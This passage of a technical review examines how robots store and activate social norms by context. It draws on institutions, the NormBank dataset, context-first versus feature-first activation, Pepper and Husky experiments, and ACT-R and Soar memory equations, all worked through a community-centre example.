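*G* is the part of the grounding that gives each agent its role. When a change in *G* gives the robot a different role, it no longer has to clear cups, but it has to queue and pay. An agent also joins or leaves an institution through a change in *G*.

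Institutions can also include norms about the order of actions and the number of people in a role. A customer may have to pay before the waiter serves the food, and a team may be limited to one goalkeeper. Designers could specify that the speeches at a memorial service come before the tea, which would capture some of what a script contains.

Permissions fit the framework less well. Tomic and colleagues include no permissions in their worked examples, so the "may" in the example is an addition. They define the meaning of a norm as the set of all courses of events that comply with it, and a robot follows an institution if its behaviour falls within the set for each of the institution's norms. A permission rules out no course of events, so the permission to whisper would not affect whether the robot follows the institution. Designers would instead have to exclude whispering from the reading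 room's ban on talking.

Before anyone acts, the framework checks that the grounding gives each role the right number of agents and that each agent is capable of what its role requires. Tomic and colleagues tested this with a children's game in which a runner visits letters marked on the floor and says a word beginning with each, while a catcher chases the runner. One of their two robots could follow another player but could not drive to a chosen spot, so it could be the catcher but not the runner. The other robot was the runner at first, and then a child took its place. To make this switch, the researchers changed only the assignment of the runner's role, not the norms.

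The game shows that a robot can act on norms in this format, but not that it can work out which norms it needs, because the researchers supplied the grounding. Tomic and colleagues list recognizing institutions as a separate problem, giving the example of two people with a ball who might be playing football, basketball or tennis.

### Large collections of situational norms

Designers can write a dozen institutions by hand, but not one for every situation a robot might meet. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NormBank*, collected 155,423 norms covering 70,215 situations. An entry combines a setting and a behaviour with a list of constraints and a label. The centre's norms would look like this:

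| Setting | Behaviour | Constraints | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | speak aloud | event is "memorial service" AND role is "helper" | unexpected |
| Café | clear away empty cups | role is "server" | expected |
| Reading room | whisper | role is "visitor" | okay |

The scheme follows the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared people in public to actors performing roles on a set. Ziems and colleagues drew 129 settings from a database of everyday concepts and a collection of labelled film scenes. They generated 928 different roles by having the language model GPT-3 complete openings such as "Some roles at a casino:". They also used GPT-3 to generate both typical and unexpected behaviours. Constraints can describe a person's role, attributes or other current behaviour, or the surroundings, such as the time of day, the noise level or the country.

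Ziems and colleagues gave paid annotators in the United States a setting and a behaviour, and asked for circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. The annotators described the circumstances by choosing constraints from menus, or by adding their own if the menus offered nothing suitable. They used 2.63 constraints per norm on average. Most earlier collections of norms started with a situation and recorded what people should do in it.

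This method produces pairs of situations that look alike but have opposite norms. A customer may drink coffee in a café, but a barista on duty may not. Ziems and colleagues point out that people usually accept drinking soda while working, and a waiter drinking soda, but not a waiter drinking soda while working. A robot could not work out the norm for the combination from the norms for its parts, so the store has to contain a norm for the combination.

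No collection can contain every combination, so Ziems and colleagues trained language models on NormBank to predict the label for pairs of setting and behaviour that the models had not seen. The best model was right 75% of the time. This may be good enough to suggest new entries for people to check, but a robot that misjudged a quarter of the norms it looked up would make too many mistakes to work at the centre.

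The human entries have problems too. Other people judged only 55% of the situations in a sample correct. GPT-3 scored 61% on the same measure when it wrote the constraints from a few examples, although its answers tended to describe more typical cases. Ziems and colleagues attribute the disagreements to differences in people's backgrounds. For example, one annotator knew the Cambodian custom of honouring ancestors at New Year and another did not. But background can't explain every strange entry, such as one in the copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, which makes eating with your hands in an arena "taboo" for a person whose condition is not "alive".

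Some entries also have the long lists of conditions that make rules brittle. In one entry, going for a walk on a country road is normal for a person who is not naked and does not have any of nine medical conditions, including malaria, appendicitis and a broken leg. A robot that applied this literally would have to rule out every item on the list before it could retrieve the permission.

The labels are a more basic problem for a robot, because "expected" covers both what duty requires and what is merely very likely. One entry labels long hair as "expected" for a woman in a banquet hall. Many women there may have long hair, but nobody demands it, so a robot that read "expected" as a prescription would mistake a common trait for a norm. Ziems and colleagues set out to describe what people do, and they warn users not to treat the entries as advice. Designers of robot planners have still begun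 to retrieve norms from NormBank, as a later section describes.

### What the formats make easy and hard

For a building like the community centre, institutions with a few handwritten norms are probably the best choice. NormBank could supply candidate norms for the staff to accept or reject, which would keep the ones about the dead diner and the long hair from reaching the robot.

Adding a norm to a list of rules takes one line, although the designers have to check whether it conflicts with the others. Adding one to an institution takes a little more work if the norm involves a new role or action, because someone has to ground that role or action. A new norm in a network has never been active alongside any other, so it has no links until the robot gathers experience or a designer guesses them. Anyone can add an entry to a collection, but the new entry will not affect a model already trained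 on the collection unless the model is trained further.

Institutions also make it easy to share norms between contexts, which is hard in NormBank because every entry begins with a setting. To ban helpers from speaking at services in the hall, the reading room and the garden, the staff would need three entries, and they would have to find all three if they later relaxed the ban. In a network, several clusters can share a node, which saves space but also lets activation spread from one context to another.

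None of the formats handles nesting well. During a memorial service at a community centre, the centre's general norms still apply unless something overrides them. Tomic and colleagues give the similar example of a game at a school, where the players still have to follow the school's norms, but they leave the relation between institutions to future work. They also allow each agent only one role. When the robot serves tea after a service, it is both a server and a helper at a mourning family's gathering, so the designers would have to invent a role that combines the norms of both. In *Norm Contextualization*, Jiang, Aldewereld and colleagues propose a more modular structure, in which designers make norms more specific for particular institutional contexts and state how the norms relate to one another.

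Olson's system divides knowledge into sets of facts called microtheories and allows them to contradict one another, as the norms of Christian and Buddhist ethics might. A more specific microtheory inherits everything in the more general one above it. Olson uses microtheories mainly to record who believes a norm, but designers could also use them for places and events, with the centre at the top, the hall below it and the memorial service below the hall. The service would then inherit the centre's ban on smoking, so nobody would have to enter it again. But it would also inherit the permission to chat in the building, so the robot would need a way to let the service's own norm prevail, such as preferring the more specific norm.

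Suppose a daughter of the deceased asks why the robot didn't answer when she spoke to it. If the robot stores its norms as rules or institutions, it can say that it was a helper at a service and that helpers must not speak aloud. If that answer sounds wrong to her, the staff know which line to change. A robot that stores its norms in a network can report only that the silence norm was active along with some others, which gives her no reason. NormBank entries do contain reasons, but often mixed with irrelevant details. In one entry, eating a pastry in a café is taboo for a server who is working, busy and hungry. A robot using this entry might tell a customer that it advised a waiter against the pastry partly because he was hungry.

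## Recognising the whole context or responding to single features

However its norms are stored, a robot has to work out from its sensor data which ones apply. In 2019, Malle and colleagues described two ways of doing this. In context-first activation, the robot collects features from its surroundings and its own knowledge until one context is likely, then activates all the norms stored under that context. In feature-first activation, single features, such as a chair, somebody else's phone or a person giving a speech, activate their own norms without the robot having to identify the context. This usually still produces the right set of norms because related features, such as speeches, rows of chairs and silent listeners, tend to occur together.

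Suppose the robot delivers a box of new books on its first day, before it has a map, and has to work out whether it is in the reading room or the café. A context-first robot treats each feature as evidence. *Do Simultaneously Viewed Objects Influence Scene Recognition Individually or as Groups?* (2014) gives the example of a coffee maker. Offices and waiting rooms may have one too, but a room with a coffee maker is more likely to be a kitchen than anything else. Malle and colleagues don't commit themselves to a formula for pooling such evidence, but the standard one is Bayes' rule, here in the form of odds:

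$$\frac{P(R \mid f_1,\dots,f_n)}{P(K \mid f_1,\dots,f_n)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(K)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(f_i \mid R)}{P(f_i \mid K)}$$

*R* is the reading room, *K* is the café, and each *f* is a feature. If the features are independent within each kind of room, each one multiplies the odds of a reading room by the ratio of its frequency in reading rooms to its frequency in cafés. Suppose the odds start even, and full bookshelves are nine times as common in reading rooms as in cafés, desk lamps four times as common, and dirty cups a third as common. A robot that sees all three gets odds of 9 × 4 × ⅓, or 12 to 1, which makes the reading room about 92% likely. The dirty cups lower the odds but don't rule out the reading room, as a rule requiring "no cups" would have. The robot then activates everything it has stored for the reading room, including the ban on phone calls, even though nobody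 is holding a phone.

A feature-first robot behaves in nearly the same way, but it activates each norm in response to a single feature. People reading activate a norm against disturbing them, open laptops activate a norm against looking at other people's screens, and shelves activate a norm of keeping one's voice down. The robot doesn't activate a norm about phones until it sees or hears one, which is usually soon enough.

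The two robots differ more when the room is empty. In the paper on their picture experiments, Malle and colleagues observe that people keep quiet behind a library bookshelf even when nobody else is around. The researchers ask whether the shelf can activate the norm directly. If it can, a feature-first robot would also be quiet in an empty reading room. But it would be just as quiet next to the shelf of cookery books in the café, where customers need to hear it.

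### When the features don't belong together

Both models work well in an ordinary reading room, so the more interesting cases are those with unusual combinations of features. Suppose the centre celebrates its tenth anniversary with a party in the reading room, with balloons, music and trays of drinks among the shelves. A context-first robot that must choose a single context will get some of the norms wrong whichever it picks. If it chooses "reading room", it whispers to guests who can't hear it over the music. If it chooses "party", it talks normally but sets down a tray of red wine on an open atlas. The guests follow a mixture of norms, since the party suspends the norm of quiet but not the norms about looking after the books.

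A feature-first robot would activate norms for both the drinks and the atlas, so it would probably keep them apart. It would also activate the norm of quiet, because the shelves are still there. That norm doesn't apply here, but nothing in the feature-first model removes it. The robot would need another way to learn that the norm of quiet doesn't apply when there is music and a crowd, and it would then be close to recognising a party.

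Designers could fix the context-first robot by giving it separate slots for the place and the event, so that it could store "reading room" and "party" together. They would still have to decide which of the place's norms still apply during which events. People also find unusual combinations hard to take in. Greene, Botros and colleagues (2015), in *What you see is what you expect*, compared improbable scenes, such as an underwater press conference, with common ones that had similar visual features. People described the improbable scenes less well, had difficulty classifying them as unusual, and were worse at detecting them in visual noise. A party in a reading room is far less strange, but a person glancing through the door might also need to look twice.

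A room can also host two activities at the same time. If a hall has a chess tournament at one end and a club lunch at the other, a single label for the whole room will be wrong for half of it. The feature-first robot does better here, because it sees chessboards at one end and plates at the other, and its active norms change as it moves between them. But when it calls out an order at the lunch tables, the chess players can hear it, and no chessboard is near enough to activate the norm of keeping quiet. A context-first robot could divide the hall into two zones, but it would have the same problem unless it knew that some norms apply beyond the zone they belong to.

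Feature-first activation has its clearest advantage in an unfamiliar setting made of familiar parts. Suppose a blood donation service sets up in the hall, and the robot has no stored context for it. A context-first robot either picks the nearest match, perhaps a clinic or a café, or finds no match and activates no norms. A feature-first robot sees a queue and joins the end, sees people lying down and keeps clear of them, and sees uniformed staff and follows their directions. It would still miss norms that no visible feature activates, such as privacy about health, and might loudly ask a visitor why the nurse had turned them away.

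### How to tell the models apart

Both robots would behave almost identically in everyday settings, so finding out which model a robot or a person uses would require altering the scene.

| Change to the scene | Context-first activation | Feature-first activation |
|---|---|---|
| Take away one cue when plenty of others remain | All norms stay active | Only the norm linked to that cue drops out |
| Take away one cue when the evidence is only just sufficient | The whole cluster drops out at once | Only the norm linked to that cue drops out |
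| Announce "this is a memorial service" in a bare room | The whole cluster becomes active | Little happens, unless the words are themselves a cue |
| Put one typical object in the wrong room | Little happens | The object's norm becomes active |

A robot's mistakes can also show which method it uses. If a context-first robot takes a memorial service for a club meeting, that one error is likely to make it speak, block the aisle and fail to hold the door. A feature-first robot that overlooks the candles would make one mistake and get the rest right.

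The picture experiments don't show whether people recognise the whole context or respond to single features, because every picture showed typical objects in their usual places. Malle and colleagues suggest that prescriptions may resemble affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the possible uses people perceive in things, such as sitting on a chair. If so, people might see that they should queue at a counter almost as directly as they see that they could lean on it. This would favour the feature-first model for prescriptions, but nobody has yet tested the idea by showing people the same objects in and out of their usual surroundings.

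Research on scene recognition provides some indirect evidence. Greene (2013), in *Statistics of high-level scene context*, describes three ways Irving Biederman thought people might form a first impression of a scene: by recognising one prominent, telling object, by recognising a few related objects and their arrangement, or by responding to properties of the whole scene. To compare the information available to people, Greene and three other observers labelled 48,167 objects in 3,499 photographs of 16 kinds of place, from bathrooms to forests. Greene then trained simple classifiers on different descriptions of the photographs.

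A classifier that had only the list of objects in each photograph was about as accurate as people at identifying places, and it needed only the 64 most informative objects to perform at its best. But it made markedly different mistakes from people. The best match to human mistakes came from statistics on how many objects a photograph contained and how they were spread across it, without their names. People therefore probably don't recognise a kitchen by first identifying objects such as a fridge and a kettle, which gives the context-first model some support.

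These results are only limited evidence about norms, however, because Greene's categories were all kinds of place and included no events such as parties or funerals. The arrangement of objects added little to the classifiers' accuracy, but it may matter much more for telling events apart. At the community centre, for example, the same chairs stand in rows for a memorial service and around tables for lunch.

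### Using norms to narrow down the context

Malle and colleagues also suggest combining the models. In their 2019 proposal, a few conspicuous objects or people first activate some norms directly. Because norms are specific to their contexts, even a few active norms should make one context much more likely than the others. The agent then tests this hypothesis by looking for other features typical of that context. If the evidence supports the hypothesis, the agent predicts which other norms should apply and can check them by watching what people do.

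At the door of the hall, the robot might first notice someone standing at the front and rows of people listening. These features activate norms against interrupting a speaker and crossing in front of an audience. Both norms would fit a lecture, a club meeting or a memorial service. The robot hypothesises that this is a memorial service and looks for a framed photograph, flowers and dark clothes. If it finds them, it activates the other norms of a service and can predict, for instance, that nobody will clap when the speaker sits down; loud applause would be a reason to reconsider the hypothesis.

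People seem to do something similar when they look at a picture. According to *To Grasp the World at a Glance* (2021), a review of research on attention, they can get the gist of a scene from a glimpse of 20 to 100 milliseconds while missing most of its details. The gist provides a rough template that can guide their attention to the parts worth inspecting. People's first guess, though, seems to come from the scene's general appearance, while in Malle and colleagues' account it comes from active norms.

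An activated norm adds no information about the context beyond the features that activated it. If a photograph with a black ribbon activates the norm of silence, and the robot then treats that norm as further evidence of a memorial service, it counts the photograph twice and becomes too confident. Other people's behaviour is new evidence, so the most useful part of the proposal is the last step, in which the robot checks whether people follow the norms it expects.

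The proposal also depends on how specific norms are to each context. Malle and colleagues cite early research in which 95% of the prescriptions people named were unique to one scene, but their later picture experiments found less specificity, especially for prohibitions. A ban on interrupting speakers, for example, does little to narrow down the possible contexts. The robot may also look only for features that would confirm its first guess. Flowers are common at both memorial services and weddings, so a robot choosing between the two should look for something that occurs at only one of them.

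Malle and colleagues recommend a simpler precaution for robots that work in a limited domain, such as a nursing home. Designers can list reliable indicators of each context the robot may encounter, and the robot can search for those instead of examining everything in view. At the community centre, the booking calendar would be the first indicator listed.

### Pepper learns five kinds of room

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) built a context-first system for Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot on wheels. Pepper had to learn both the contexts and their norms. An operator drove it to ten locations on the Pennsylvania State University campus, two each of bathroom, classroom, library, office and kitchen.

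At each location, Pepper filmed the room while turning its head from side to side. A neural network already trained on a large collection of photographs of places converted each frame into a list of numbers. The first frame of a new kind of room started a group. Each later frame joined the nearest group if it was similar enough, and otherwise started another. Pepper discarded the images and kept only the average and spread of each group. Such systems often forget old categories when they learn new ones, so Pepper generated artificial examples of the earlier rooms from the stored averages and spreads, and trained a small classifier on these and the new frames.

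Pepper used the distance to the nearest stored average to judge whether a room was of a known kind, and the classifier to name it. It spoke its guess aloud, and the experimenter typed in the correct label. Pepper was right about four of the five locations from new categories and four of the five from categories it had already learned. This is encouraging, because rooms of the same kind could look very different, but eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true accuracy between about 44% and 97%. Pepper was also slow, taking about 42 seconds per guess, mostly to record the video. A robot that stood in the doorway turning its head for that long would disturb a memorial service.

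Pepper then asked about norms for its six possible actions: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking. At each location it asked up to three randomly picked yes-or-no questions about whether one of these actions was permissible there. It stored the answers as intervals between 0 and 1, following the approach of Sarathy and colleagues. A first "yes" gave [1, 1] and a first "no" gave [0, 0]. The experimenter said that talking quietly was not permissible in the first library but was permissible in the second, so the interval went from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. For talking quietly in a kitchen, Pepper ended up with [0.5, 1], presumably because the "yes" came first. The first answer therefore counted for more than the second, although one "yes" and one "no" should amount to the same evidence in either order.

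Ayub and Wagner's results also suggest a more serious problem. Pepper obtained an interval for 24 of the 30 combinations of room and action, and six of those intervals reflect contradictory answers. Since Pepper could ask at most 30 questions, it must have asked about those six combinations twice and the other 18 once. So it got opposite answers whenever it asked the same question about two rooms of the same kind. Every interval that looks certain is based on a single answer.

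One of the answers was that being quiet is not permissible in a library, which is hard to believe of any library. Ayub and Wagner based the answers on earlier research by Sarathy and colleagues, in which most people left being quiet off the list of things a library allows, probably because it is required. Pepper may have stored that omission as a "no". Perhaps the two libraries also had different norms, and "library" is too broad a context, but that would not easily explain this answer.

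The experimenter corrected every wrong guess before the questions began, so the study didn't test the effects of mistaking a library for an office. Pepper also never used the norms to decide what to do, which Ayub and Wagner left for later work.

### From a recognised place to a refused command

Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021) connected context recognition to a planner in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*. Their robot, a wheeled Clearpath Husky, recognises places with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. The software divides the cloud into small blocks and learns which blocks and which of their features best identify each place. It then outputs a label such as "corridor", which becomes part of the planner's description of the current situation.

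Operators enter the norms in advance, and the planner converts each one into a constraint on the whole plan. For a prohibition, the constraint is:

$$C \Rightarrow \text{forbidden}(x) \quad \equiv \quad \forall k\; \neg\,(C_k \wedge x_k)$$

Under a prohibition, the robot must not do *x* at any step where context *C* holds. Under an obligation, it must do *x* at every such step. The norms of a context therefore constrain a plan only at the steps where the robot is in that context.

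Jackson and colleagues tested the system with four contexts (a corridor, a lab, a study room and a washroom) and one norm, which forbade taking pictures in the washroom. In each place, the robot was told to report who was there. To do so, it had to make a noise to get people's attention, take a picture and then report. In the first three places, the planner returned these three steps. In the washroom, it found no acceptable plan and returned the reason, which was that taking a picture is incompatible with being in the washroom. The robot could use this to explain its refusal. Without planning ahead, a robot that checked only its next action would have made the noise in the washroom before discovering that it couldn't take the picture.

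This was a small demonstration. To avoid gathering students during the COVID-19 pandemic, Jackson and colleagues played back LiDAR data they had recorded earlier, and the robot planned its actions without carrying them out. They report no figures for how often it recognised the places correctly. Because the test used only one norm, it also couldn't show whether the robot would activate the right cluster out of many.

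The norm as written could cause trouble in longer plans. It forbids the robot from being in the washroom while the statement "did take picture" is true, and in this kind of planner an action's effects normally stay true until something cancels them. A robot that had to photograph the corridor and then deliver towels to the washroom might find no acceptable plan, even though the errand would violate nobody's privacy.

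For the community centre, the choice of sensor is a bigger limitation. Jackson and colleagues chose a method that recognises a place despite changes in lighting, furniture and human activity, which a robot needs in order to know that it is in the hall. But the furniture and the people distinguish a memorial service from a club lunch, so the better the method ignores them, the less it reveals about which event is going on. They note that further sensing could supply other kinds of context.

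Other designs adjust a robot's behaviour to the social situation. Ribino and Lodato describe a robot that adds actions to its plan or deletes them according to the norms of the situation. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) proposes an architecture that lets a robot recognise, follow and learn norms while interacting with people. It combines explicit reasoning about beliefs and goals, fuzzy logic (in which a statement can be true to a degree) and large language models.

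### What robots can now see

In 2019, Malle and colleagues judged that artificial agents could classify objects fairly well but could not yet recognise the relations that define a context, such as a person in a particular role doing a particular thing in a particular space. They thought this was partly because a scene contains so many possible relations and some only become visible over time.

That judgement is now out of date, because vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can describe such relations in ordinary sentences. Given a photograph of the hall, a current model can describe a woman reading from a sheet of paper to rows of people in dark clothes, with a framed portrait beside her, and classify the event as probably a memorial service. Many of these models also accept video, so they can track how a scene develops.

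This removes much of the practical case for feature-first activation, which was attractive partly because chairs were much easier to recognise than occasions. It also helps with the party among the bookshelves. Pepper had to give each location one label from a list, but a vision-language model can describe the scene as "an anniversary party in a library". The difficulty then moves from perception to retrieval, because that description may match no entry in the robot's store of norms. A later section covers whether robots run by such models activate the right norms.

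A camera also can't always show what the occasion is. If the hall is set out with rows of chairs and nobody has arrived yet, the robot couldn't tell from even a perfect description of the scene whether to expect a funeral or a chess club meeting. It could find out from the booking calendar, provided the staff keep it up to date. In case they don't, the designers could keep a few direct links from features to norms, such as one from a silent, seated crowd to a ban on speaking aloud. The robot could then keep quiet at the door while it worked out what the occasion was.

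## Retrieving norms by spreading activation

A robot has to use what it perceives to find particular norms in its store, whether it recognises the reading room as a whole or responds to its shelves. Spreading activation is a graded alternative to rules with conditions, which make this step all or nothing. Each stored item has an activation, a number that rises when the robot perceives something related to the item. The robot retrieves the items with the highest activation.

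Spreading activation comes from research on how people remember the meanings of words. As Pavlović, Krész and Hajdu recount in *SA-RAG* (2026), an early computer model stored concepts in a hierarchy, with canaries under birds and birds under animals. To check a sentence such as "a canary is a bird", the model activated both concepts and spread activation along the links from each until the two paths met. People took longer to confirm that a canary is an animal than that it is a bird, which fits the idea that the activation has further to travel. In 1975 the psychologists Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus proposed a network without the strict hierarchy. In their theory, activation spreads from a concept to all its neighbours at once, travels better along strong links, and fades with distance. The sight of bookshelves might activate "library" strongly and, through it, "quiet" more weakly.

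### The equations of ACT-R

ACT-R is a cognitive architecture, a software framework in which psychologists build models of human thinking and compare them with people's response times and errors. Its long-term memory consists of small units of knowledge, which ACT-R users call chunks. For a robot, each chunk could be a norm. Anderson and colleagues, in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, define the activation of chunk *i* as a sum, to which a tutorial, ACT-R's *Unit 5* (2005), adds a term for noise:

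$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji} + \varepsilon$$

The base level *B* reflects how often and how recently the agent has used the chunk. The sum adds the support the chunk gets from each current cue *j*, and ε is random noise.

The base level depends on the agent's past uses of the chunk:

$$B_i = \ln\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} t_k^{-d}\right)$$

*n* is the number of uses, *t* is the time since each one, and *d* is the rate of decay, which modellers nearly always set to 0.5. With time in seconds, a norm that the robot used once, a minute ago, has a base level of −2.05. After an hour it is −4.09 and after a day −5.68, so forgetting is fast at first and then slows. Negative values are normal, because only the comparison with other chunks and with a threshold matters. Frequent use raises the base level because each use adds to the total. The formula comes from a study of how well an item's past occurrences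 predict that somebody will need it again, and the base level represents the logarithm of the odds that they will.

The cues share a fixed total weight, normally 1, so each of three cues has a weight *W* of one third. The strength of the link from a cue to a chunk is:

$$S_{ji} = S - \ln(\text{fan}_j)$$

*S* is a constant, usually between 1.5 and 2, and the fan is the number of chunks the cue points to. A cue that points to many chunks therefore activates each one only weakly. Psychologists call this the fan effect. In a 1974 experiment that the tutorial reproduces, people learned 26 sentences such as "A hippie is in the park" and then had to distinguish them from new ones. They recognised a sentence in 1.11 seconds if its person and place appeared in no other sentence, and in 1.36 seconds if each appeared in three sentences.

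Anderson (1983) explains this by saying that a concept with many links spreads its activation more thinly along each. According to *The Connection Between Associative Memory and Semantic Similarity* (2026), recall also becomes less accurate when several memories match a cue. Practice reduces the effect without removing it. In an experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe, people practised the same sentences for ten days. By the end they recognised the high-fan sentences faster than they had recognised the low-fan ones at the start, but still clearly more slowly than they now recognised the low-fan ones.

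A threshold, τ, decides whether the agent retrieves the chunk at all. Because activation is noisy, the threshold gives only a probability:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A_i - \tau)/s}}$$

The noise parameter *s* is typically about 0.4. At that value, a chunk's chance of retrieval is 50% at the threshold, about 92% one unit above it, and about 8% one unit below. Each extra unit of activation also cuts retrieval time by nearly two thirds.

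The fan effect is an attractive feature for a robot. People are in almost every room, so a person's presence should have little influence on which norms the robot retrieves, while a rarer cue, such as a book of condolence, should have a lot.

### From the café to the reading room

Suppose the robot offers somebody coffee in the café, then drives to the reading room to collect a book. It sees bookshelves, a seated reader and a desk phone. In its memory, shelves are linked to three norms, seated people to 20, and phones to two. "Keep quiet" is linked to both shelves and seated people, "answer a ringing phone" only to phones, and "offer coffee" only to seated people. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that the robot has used each norm only once, there is no noise, and the constant *S* is 3.

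| Norm | Last used | Base level | Support from cues | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | a day ago | −5.683 | (1.901 + 0.004) ÷ 3 = 0.635 | −5.048 |
| Answer a ringing phone | an hour ago | −4.094 | 2.307 ÷ 3 = 0.769 | −3.325 |
| Offer coffee | a minute ago | −2.047 | 0.004 ÷ 3 = 0.001 | −2.046 |

The café's norm has much the higher activation because the robot used it a minute ago, although the cues in the reading room give it practically no support. With the usual amount of noise, "keep quiet" would come first only about once in 200 attempts. The example also understates the café norm's advantage, because a robot on café duty would offer coffee many times in a shift. If it had done so once a minute for the past hour, the activation of "offer coffee" would be about +0.60.

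Giving the cues more weight doesn't make "keep quiet" the top norm. If the designers raise the total weight from 1 to about 2.7, the phone norm overtakes the coffee norm, and at about 5.7 "keep quiet" overtakes the coffee norm too. But "keep quiet" can never catch up with the phone norm, which starts from a higher base level and gains more from each increase. The phone norm requires nothing of the robot as long as the phone isn't ringing, yet a robot that retrieved only the top norm would never retrieve "keep quiet", whatever weight the designers chose.

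A weight of 5.7 is also hard to justify. In Brasoveanu's *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory* (2015), the strength of a link approximates the logarithm of how much more likely the agent is to need a chunk when the cue is present. This makes the activation equation roughly Bayes' rule in logarithms, with the base level as the prior odds and each cue as a piece of evidence. If the three cues were independent, Bayes' rule would count each one once, for a total weight of 3. At that weight, "offer coffee" still has a higher activation than "keep quiet" (−2.04 versus −3.78). A weight of 5.7 would count every cue almost twice. It would also make the robot overreact to mistakes. If the robot mistook a picture on a poster for a phone, the phone norm would gain as much activation as if it had been used about 80 times as often.

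The main problem is the base level, which relies on recent use. Recent use is a good sign that an agent will need something again if its circumstances stay the same, but the formula doesn't account for the change in a robot's circumstances when it drives through a door.

### What other repairs cost

If the robot used neither norm again, "keep quiet" would overtake "offer coffee" in activation after more than nine hours. Using "keep quiet" twenty times yesterday instead of once would make the two about equal, but only if the robot had offered coffee just once.

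The designers could lower the threshold so that the robot retrieves more norms. They would have to set it near −6 to give "keep quiet" a good chance of being retrieved. But at that setting, whenever the robot entered a room, it would usually also retrieve any norm it had used in the past 45 hours, even without a cue for it.

Better links would make little difference. If the designers removed two of the three links from shelves, so that shelves pointed only to "keep quiet", the norm's activation would rise by just 0.37. Raising the constant *S* to a little over 12 would put "keep quiet" first, because two cues support it and only one supports each of the others. But with such a high constant, even a cue that pointed to a thousand norms would give each of them a large boost, when the fan is meant to weaken such cues.

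With an ordinary constant, large fans cause the opposite problem. The link from seated people in the example is already close to zero, and one more norm about seated people would make it negative. Seeing a reader would then make every norm about readers harder to retrieve. With a constant of 2, this would happen at the eighth norm. Fisher, Fegley and colleagues report in *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R* that the software prevents this by default by keeping the total support from cues at or above zero. They point out that typical experiments have tested fans of only one to four. People would need between 11 and 33 hours of study to learn the material for a fan of 100, so nobody knows whether the formula describes human memory at that scale. A robot with hundreds of norms would be well outside the tested range.

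Telling the robot which room it is in helps only slightly if the designers simply add "reading room" as a fourth cue. With links to five norms, the new cue raises the activation of "keep quiet" only from −5.05 to −4.86, because four cues now share the weight that three had before and each has less influence.

The room works much better as a filter. When an ACT-R model requests a chunk, it can specify part of the contents, and only chunks that match the request compete. If every norm has a slot for its place, the robot can request norms for the reading room, which excludes "offer coffee" no matter how recently the robot used it. This is a form of context-first activation and has the same weakness if the robot mistakes the room. The designers would also have to enter building-wide norms, such as answering the phone, under every room, or the filter would exclude them too.

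The robot could also keep a separate history of use for each place. "Offer coffee" would then have a high base level in the café and none in the reading room, where the robot has never used it. This keeps the benefit of recency, but the robot would still need to recognise the room, and it would have no history in a new one.

The robot could also rehearse norms before it needs them. If it retrieved "keep quiet" ten seconds before reaching the door, the norm's activation would be about −0.5 on arrival, well above that of the other norms. The robot would have to identify which norms to rehearse, but it can usually do this from its map and its errand. Rehearsal is less useful for the hall, because the map doesn't show that a memorial service has replaced lunch.

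For the community centre, the filter is probably the best of these options, and adding rehearsal would take little extra work. Spreading activation can rank the norms that remain, but it can't replace context recognition, because both the filter and rehearsal need another part of the robot to identify the place.

### One norm or several

A robot usually needs several norms at once, and the filter does not solve this problem. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) compares ACT-R with Soar, an architecture intended mainly for building capable AI agents. Both retrieve one chunk at a time, and both can suppress chunks they have just retrieved so that the next request returns something else. In the example, the robot would retrieve "offer coffee" first and the phone norm second. It would retrieve "keep quiet" only on the third request, if the threshold allowed it, and might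 already have spoken to the reader by then.

Soar's memory also uses base levels that depend on recency and frequency, so it would have the same problem with the coffee norm. The main difference from ACT-R is how far activation spreads. In ACT-R it spreads one step, from the contents of working memory to the chunks that share them, so the shelves can only raise the activation of norms whose entries mention shelves. In Soar it can spread through several levels, up to a limit that the designer sets. The shelves could activate the chunk for "reading room", which could then activate "don't photograph readers", a norm that has no direct connection with shelves. Activation can thus pass from features to norms through contexts, and the robot never has to choose a single context label. However, each extra step also activates more norms that are irrelevant to the room.

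Soar has a separate memory for episodes, which are past snapshots of the agent's working memory. Given a partial description of a situation, this memory returns the most recent episode that matches fully or, if none does, the best match. On entering the reading room, the robot could recall its last visit and reuse the norms that were active then. This would avoid the coffee problem, because the last visit to the reading room is the best match even if a hundred visits to the café are more recent. However, the robot would also repeat any mistake it made last time.

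Another part of Soar may suit norms better than either memory. Laird describes elaboration rules, which run in parallel, add information to working memory when their conditions match, and withdraw it when the conditions stop matching. If the robot stored its norms this way, every norm whose conditions held would become active together, and "offer coffee" would deactivate when the robot left the café. But this is the list of conditional rules again, and it is just as brittle. Designers therefore have to choose between spreading activation, which tolerates missing cues but ranks norms by habit, and elaboration rules, which ignore habit but depend on every cue.

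### How seriously a group takes a norm

Frequency of use is also a poor guide to how much a norm matters. If the robot last practised "leave when the fire alarm sounds" a year ago, the norm's base level would be about −8.6, far below that of every norm in the example, though the staff would surely want the robot to retrieve it first when the alarm goes off.

Simulated agents in the EMIL family learn norms from one another's behaviour and messages. One version, EMIL-I-A, gives every norm a salience between 0 and 1, which represents how prominent and active the norm seems to be in the agent's group. This is closer to importance than to what psychologists often mean by "salient", which is that somebody is thinking about the norm at the moment.

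Agents update a norm's salience from several kinds of social evidence, each with its own weight:

| What the agent notices | Weight |
|---|---|
| It complies with the norm itself | +0.99 |
| It violates the norm itself | −0.99 |
| Somebody reminds others of the norm | +0.99 |
| Somebody penalises a violation and makes clear that it broke the norm | +0.99 |
| Somebody penalises a violation without explaining why | +0.33 |
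| Others comply | +0.33 |
| Others violate the norm and nobody punishes them | −0.66 |

In the reading room, a visitor who tells a caller "you can't talk on the phone in here" would count three times as much as one who sits quietly. If nobody corrected the caller, the norm's salience would fall. The designers based the weights on research on littering by Cialdini and colleagues, but they chose the exact values for a simulation. A robot would need values fitted to real people.

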